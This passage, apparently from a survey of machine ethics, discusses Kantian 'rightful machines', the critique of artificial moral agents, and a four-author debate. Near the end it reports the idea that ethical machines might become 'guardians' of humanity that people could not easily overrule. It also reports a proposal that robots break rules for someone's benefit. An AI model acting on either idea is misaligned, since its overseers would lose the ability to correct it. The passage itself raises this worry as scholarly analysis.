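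Wright applies the proposal to the "trolley problem". In one version, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track with five people on it or turn onto a track with one. In another, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. About 90 per cent of people say they would turn the trolley, and about 90 per cent say they would not push the man. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, which sets out the same proposal, explains the second judgement by distinguishing justice from ethics. The duty not to kill the man is a duty of right, and the duty to help the five is an ethical one, so the bystander must not push him.

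The driver's case is harder because the duties not to kill the one and not to kill the five are both duties of right. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* treats this conflict as a fault in the law. On this view, the axiom of standard deontic logic that rules out opposite obligations is a demand on lawmakers to revise conflicting duties until they are consistent, and nobody may rightfully enforce either duty until they do. The paper does not settle the case by counting deaths, because if justice forbids violating one person's rights for the greater good, it is not obvious that preventing more violations is an exception.

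This gives the decision to the right people, but it does not settle what a car should do if its brakes fail before the law has changed. The proposal also leaves out some conduct people want from machines. Where the law does not oblige bystanders to rescue strangers, a machine that enforced only duties of right would have no reason to do what Winfield's robot did and stop someone from walking into a hole. Its owner could add a duty to rescue, which seems harmless if the rescue interferes with nobody's rights.

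Giving justice priority over ethics is itself a philosophical position. Wright replies that almost every modern philosopher accepts it in some form, and cites John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. If so, the proposal narrows the disagreement, though people who accept the general principle may still dispute which laws pass the test of possible consent. In the calendar example, such an overseer would enforce whatever privacy law requires and leave Anna and Ben to disagree about openness.

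MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, would delegate far more to machines. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it, and considers the making of law as well as its administration and enforcement. Wright's argument supports automating enforcement at most. Under Kant's theory, only a public authority that represents everyone may decide what the law is, and a machine would not gain that authority by applying rules consistently.

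### Whether machines need ethics at all

A different objection is that good engineering makes ethical reasoning unnecessary. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins develop it from the way people already deal with dangerous technology:

1. A machine needs ethical reasoning to prevent harm only if safety features and limits on its use cannot prevent that harm.
2. Safety features and limits on use have always been the solution. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and nobody uses chainsaws in a nursery.
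3. The builders of ethical machines have therefore not shown that anyone needs them.

They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home may affect vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They think calling a safe robot "moral" misleads people into believing it cares about them. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning until builders give better reasons for making them. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* likewise asks supporters to explain how such machines would make society more equal or improve human morality.

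Evidence from language-model agents partly supports them. Simple checks in ordinary code could enforce most of the stated requirements that Hong and colleagues examined. A check that stops an agent from cancelling a completed flight is a safety feature, like the guard on a lawnmower.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples, however, shows that a safety feature can involve an ethical choice. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car won't start because of its built-in breath test. They use the case to show how hard it is to know when a machine should overrule a person. But the lock works as intended and traps her without any ethical reasoning. Whoever designed it decided, perhaps without noticing, that preventing drunk driving always comes first. A more flexible machine might let her escape, but a drunk driver might also deceive it with a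 false story.

The researchers who replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* do not share a single defence:

- Fabio Fossa argues that the task determines whether a machine has a moral role. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the task delegates a moral role to the machine, whether or not anyone intended this.
- Susan and Michael Anderson say that machines whose actions matter ethically are already being developed, so someone has to work on their ethics. They would keep people in charge where the ethics is in dispute.
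- Adam Poulsen expects a shortage of carers to make such robots necessary. A care robot that can reason about values could adapt to each patient, for example by recognising that a lonely one needs company. He would restrict its choices to situations defined in advance, and would not give a surgical robot such freedom.
- Alan Winfield regards the work as a scientific attempt to model moral behaviour, and doubts that anyone should use such machines in the real world.

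Winfield's answer is notable because he built the rescue robot. He justifies research on ethical machines but accepts much of the case against selling them.

Fossa's reply is the most relevant to overseers. Anna's and Ben's assistants are both safe, and no guard or sensor would remove the conflict between their instructions. If the calendar program resolves the conflict, the program takes the role an office manager would otherwise have. The designers can avoid this by having the program refer every conflict to a person, which is reasonable for meetings but impractical for thousands of agents that exchange messages every second.

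Even a machine that reasoned about ethics better than people do might harm the people who rely on it. Aristotle thought that people acquire moral understanding through practice, and that a good life requires it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor for the worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose their moral skills. They present this as a possibility and give no measurements. The risk presumably depends on which decisions people hand over. Parents who let a smart home settle every disagreement with their children might lose much more practice than people who let a program check credentials.

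Keeping a person in charge is only a partial remedy, because someone who approves every recommendation gets little practice too. It may also stop working over time, since it relies on people recognising bad recommendations, which is one of the skills they might lose. An organisation could reduce the problem by asking its staff to judge some cases themselves before they read the program's verdict.

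### A debate between four builders

The people who build these systems disagree about many of the same questions. In a joint 2023 paper, Vivek Nallur, Louise Dennis, and the pair Bringsjord and Govindarajulu set out three separate positions and then look for common ground.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claim that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Their remedy is the "Four Steps", in which people choose an ethical theory and engineers build it into the machine as logic. They consider it impossible to automate ethics through machine learning alone, because ethical principles are statements. They argue that nobody can coherently call a program unfair without a definition of fairness. This shows that people need principles to state and defend a criticism, but not that a machine needs them to reach good verdicts, since a child can recognise an unfair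 share of cake without being able to define fairness.

They also state as a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. They define an agent as anything that maps perceptions to actions, count it as moral if it can carry out the Four Steps, and use a definition of free will that a programmed machine can meet. Nallur and Dennis accept that the theorem follows from these definitions, but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent.

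Dennis thinks that different machines need different amounts of ethical reasoning. Some need it for every decision, others need only a governor with clear rules, and for a few a learned system may be enough. Her main concern is the information that people put into the logic. Her example is a smart home that applies the doctrine of double effect and has to turn on the lights so that a family can get out at night. It can go wrong as follows:

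1. Turning on the lights helps the family to leave.
2. It also uses electricity.
3. An engineer has recorded the use of electricity as harmful, and as an intended consequence of turning on the lights.
4. Double effect forbids any action with a harmful intended consequence.
5. The house therefore leaves the family in the dark.

The reasoning is valid and the program applies the principle correctly, but line 3 is wrong. The engineer can correct it by recording electricity use as either unintended or harmless. Both changes give the right result here, but they make different claims, and one of them might cause trouble in another situation. For instance, if the engineer records all electricity use as harmless, there will be no reason for the house to turn the lights off when everyone has left. Dennis adds that philosophers have no satisfactory account of what it would mean for a machine to intend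 an outcome, so the engineer cannot look up the answer.

Nallur objects that the Four Steps begin with the choice of a theory, while in real problems several principles may apply at once. He works on robots for elderly people, including a "telepresence" robot that lets relatives and carers see and talk to someone from a distance. If the robot follows a patient into the bedroom, the carer's need to check on the patient conflicts with the patient's privacy. Following a rule about privacy may lead to a different action than calculating well-being. Nallur would have the robot store what the people affected prefer in each kind of situation, and choose the principle they favour. He also wants it to be free to break a rule for someone's benefit, as people sometimes do. This makes the robot more flexible, but it does not help when the carer and the patient have different preferences.

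Bringsjord and Govindarajulu admit they have no solution to this problem. After formalising the main ethical theories, they found them to be "pairwise inconsistent", meaning that any two contradict each other. An engineer therefore cannot make a machine more ethical by giving it all the theories at once, because in a standard logic it could then prove that any action was obligatory. They are looking for a small selection of principles that would avoid the contradictions, and consider Nallur's work relevant to the search.

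They also worry that a machine that follows the Four Steps might be helpless against unethical machines that are more powerful or more intelligent. They suggest that ethical machines may have to become superior "guardians" of humanity, and accept that this idea needs debate. Such guardians would make every objection in this section more serious, because people could no longer easily overrule one whose principles turned out to be wrong.

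The four nevertheless agree on several points:

- Some machines already affect people in ethically important ways, and the four would be extremely wary of letting machines make life-and-death decisions in battle.
- People remain responsible for the machines they design, whether or not those machines count as moral agents.
- Engineers can formalise and implement ethical reasoning that is adequate for many applications, though there may be no single best way to do so.
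- Most current systems whose decisions have ethical effects should use such formal methods.
- Designers still need to test these systems, consult the people affected and monitor the systems after release, because it is often hard to tell when a principle applies.

The third point is compatible with McDowell's view, because rules can be good enough for a freight yard or a medicine dispenser even if no set of rules covers the whole of ethics. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hope that eventually only formally verified systems will be allowed to take ethically significant actions. Verification would improve the smart home only if someone chose the right property to verify. Checking that the house always follows double effect would not reveal the error about electricity, but checking that the lights come on in every evacuation would.
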